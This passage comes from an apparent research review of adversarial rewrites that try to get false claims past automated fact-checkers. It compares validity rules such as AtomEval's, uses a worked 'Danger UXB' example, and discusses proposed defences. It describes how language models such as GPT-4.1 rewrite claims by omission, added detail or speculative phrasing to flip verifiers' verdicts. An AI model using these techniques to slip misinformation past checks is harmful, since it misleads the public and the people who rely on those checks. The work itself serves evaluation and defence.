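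The choice of rule matters as much as the choice of model. When Mistral attacked by leaving information out of the claim, about 56% of its successes were valid under the weighted score, but only 1 of 459 was valid under the later rule. The verifiers and instructions had also changed, but such a large difference suggests that many claims counted as valid under the weighted score had lost essential content.

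### One claim and four rewrites

The claim "Danger UXB is a desk" shows what the later rule accepts. The evidence describes *Danger UXB* as a British television series from 1979, so the claim is refuted. GPT-4.1 wrote these versions (the last two shortened):

| Rewrite | Changed the verifier's verdict | Valid under the later rule |
|---|---|---|
| Danger UXB is a television series | Yes | No |
| Danger UXB is a piece of furniture | No | No |
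| Danger UXB is a desk once used in a government office | No | Yes |
| Danger UXB, which shares its name with a television series, is a type of desk | Yes | Yes |

The first rewrite is true, so the verifier's changed verdict is correct, although a raw success rate would count it as an error. The second is still false, but it drops the claim that Danger UXB is a desk. The third keeps the original claim and adds a detail.

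The last rewrite is the only valid success of the four, and its validity is doubtful. In it, the desk merely shares its name with the series. Evidence about the series does not refute the existence of a desk with the same name, so the correct verdict may now be "not enough information". The rewrite keeps the words of the original claim but changes what the name refers to, and AtomEval does not test for that change.

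This rewrite imitates the Columbia team's methods. Rewrites of this kind by GPT-4.1 produced more valid successes against BERT than any other combination, 171 out of 189. That count is less reliable than it looks, although one example is not enough to tell how many of the others have the same problem.

A similarity score would not separate these cases either. When GPT-4.1's omissions changed BERT's verdict, the rewritten claims had an average similarity of 0.84 to the originals, yet 78 of the 83 were invalid. Ou and colleagues used the same similarity model with a final threshold of 0.70, so they had to rely mainly on other tests to catch invalid rewrites. They also screened for contradictions and had people review doubtful cases, so the rate of invalid claims among their rewrites could still be much lower.

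### Where fair rewording ends

Whether a rewrite keeps its verdict depends on which claim follows from which:

- A false claim stays false if the original follows from the rewrite.
- A true claim stays true if the rewrite follows from the original.

AtomEval's later rule checks only the condition for false claims, which is enough because all the claims in AtomEval are refuted. For example, if Danger UXB is not a desk, it cannot be a desk from a government office, so the added detail leaves the claim false. The same rule would fail on true claims because an added detail can change the verdict, as Duff McKagan's birthplace did in the Columbia set. The strict check in DECEIVE-AFC covers both conditions, but the final automatic check does not guarantee either one.

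Speculative phrasing is especially likely to change a claim's meaning. Cen and colleagues give the example "historical narratives suggest Lincoln died in 1900". This is partly a claim about what the narratives say, and it could be true of some narratives even though Lincoln died in 1865. Ou and colleagues describe conditional and speculative phrasing as leaving a claim's truth value unchanged, but that holds only if the reader ignores the added words. A fact-checker that takes them literally may reasonably reach a different verdict.

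Keeping the verdict is also a weaker requirement than keeping the claim. "Danger UXB is a piece of furniture" has a known verdict, so it is a fair test of whether a verifier makes mistakes, and the organisers of the 2019 contest would have had no reason to reject it. But it no longer contains the original falsehood, so it cannot show whether someone could get that falsehood past a fact-checker. AtomEval's stricter standard is the right one for that purpose. Both studies report success rates as a measure of how well misinformation can escape detection, so both need rewrites that preserve the specific falsehood.

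### Proposed defences

Ou and colleagues propose two defences but test neither. One is to fine-tune the language model on pairs of original and rewritten claims, so that it learns not to be misled by common changes. This training requires correct labels for the rewritten claims. If the data labels "Danger UXB is a television series" as refuted because the original claim was, the model learns to reject a true statement. Even with correct labels, the benefit may be narrow, as it was when Aarnes and Setty trained a verifier on altered numbers.

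The other proposal is to check the steps before the verdict: whether the system has interpreted the claim correctly, whether its search queries fit the claim, and whether the sources are reliable. Magomere and colleagues successfully corrected misspelled claims before the search, which supports part of this proposal. If rewrites work largely because they keep the search from finding published fact-checks, a similar step might undo much of their effect. However, it would have to replace indirect descriptions with names as well as correct spelling, and it could change a claim's meaning, as an attacker's rewrite can.
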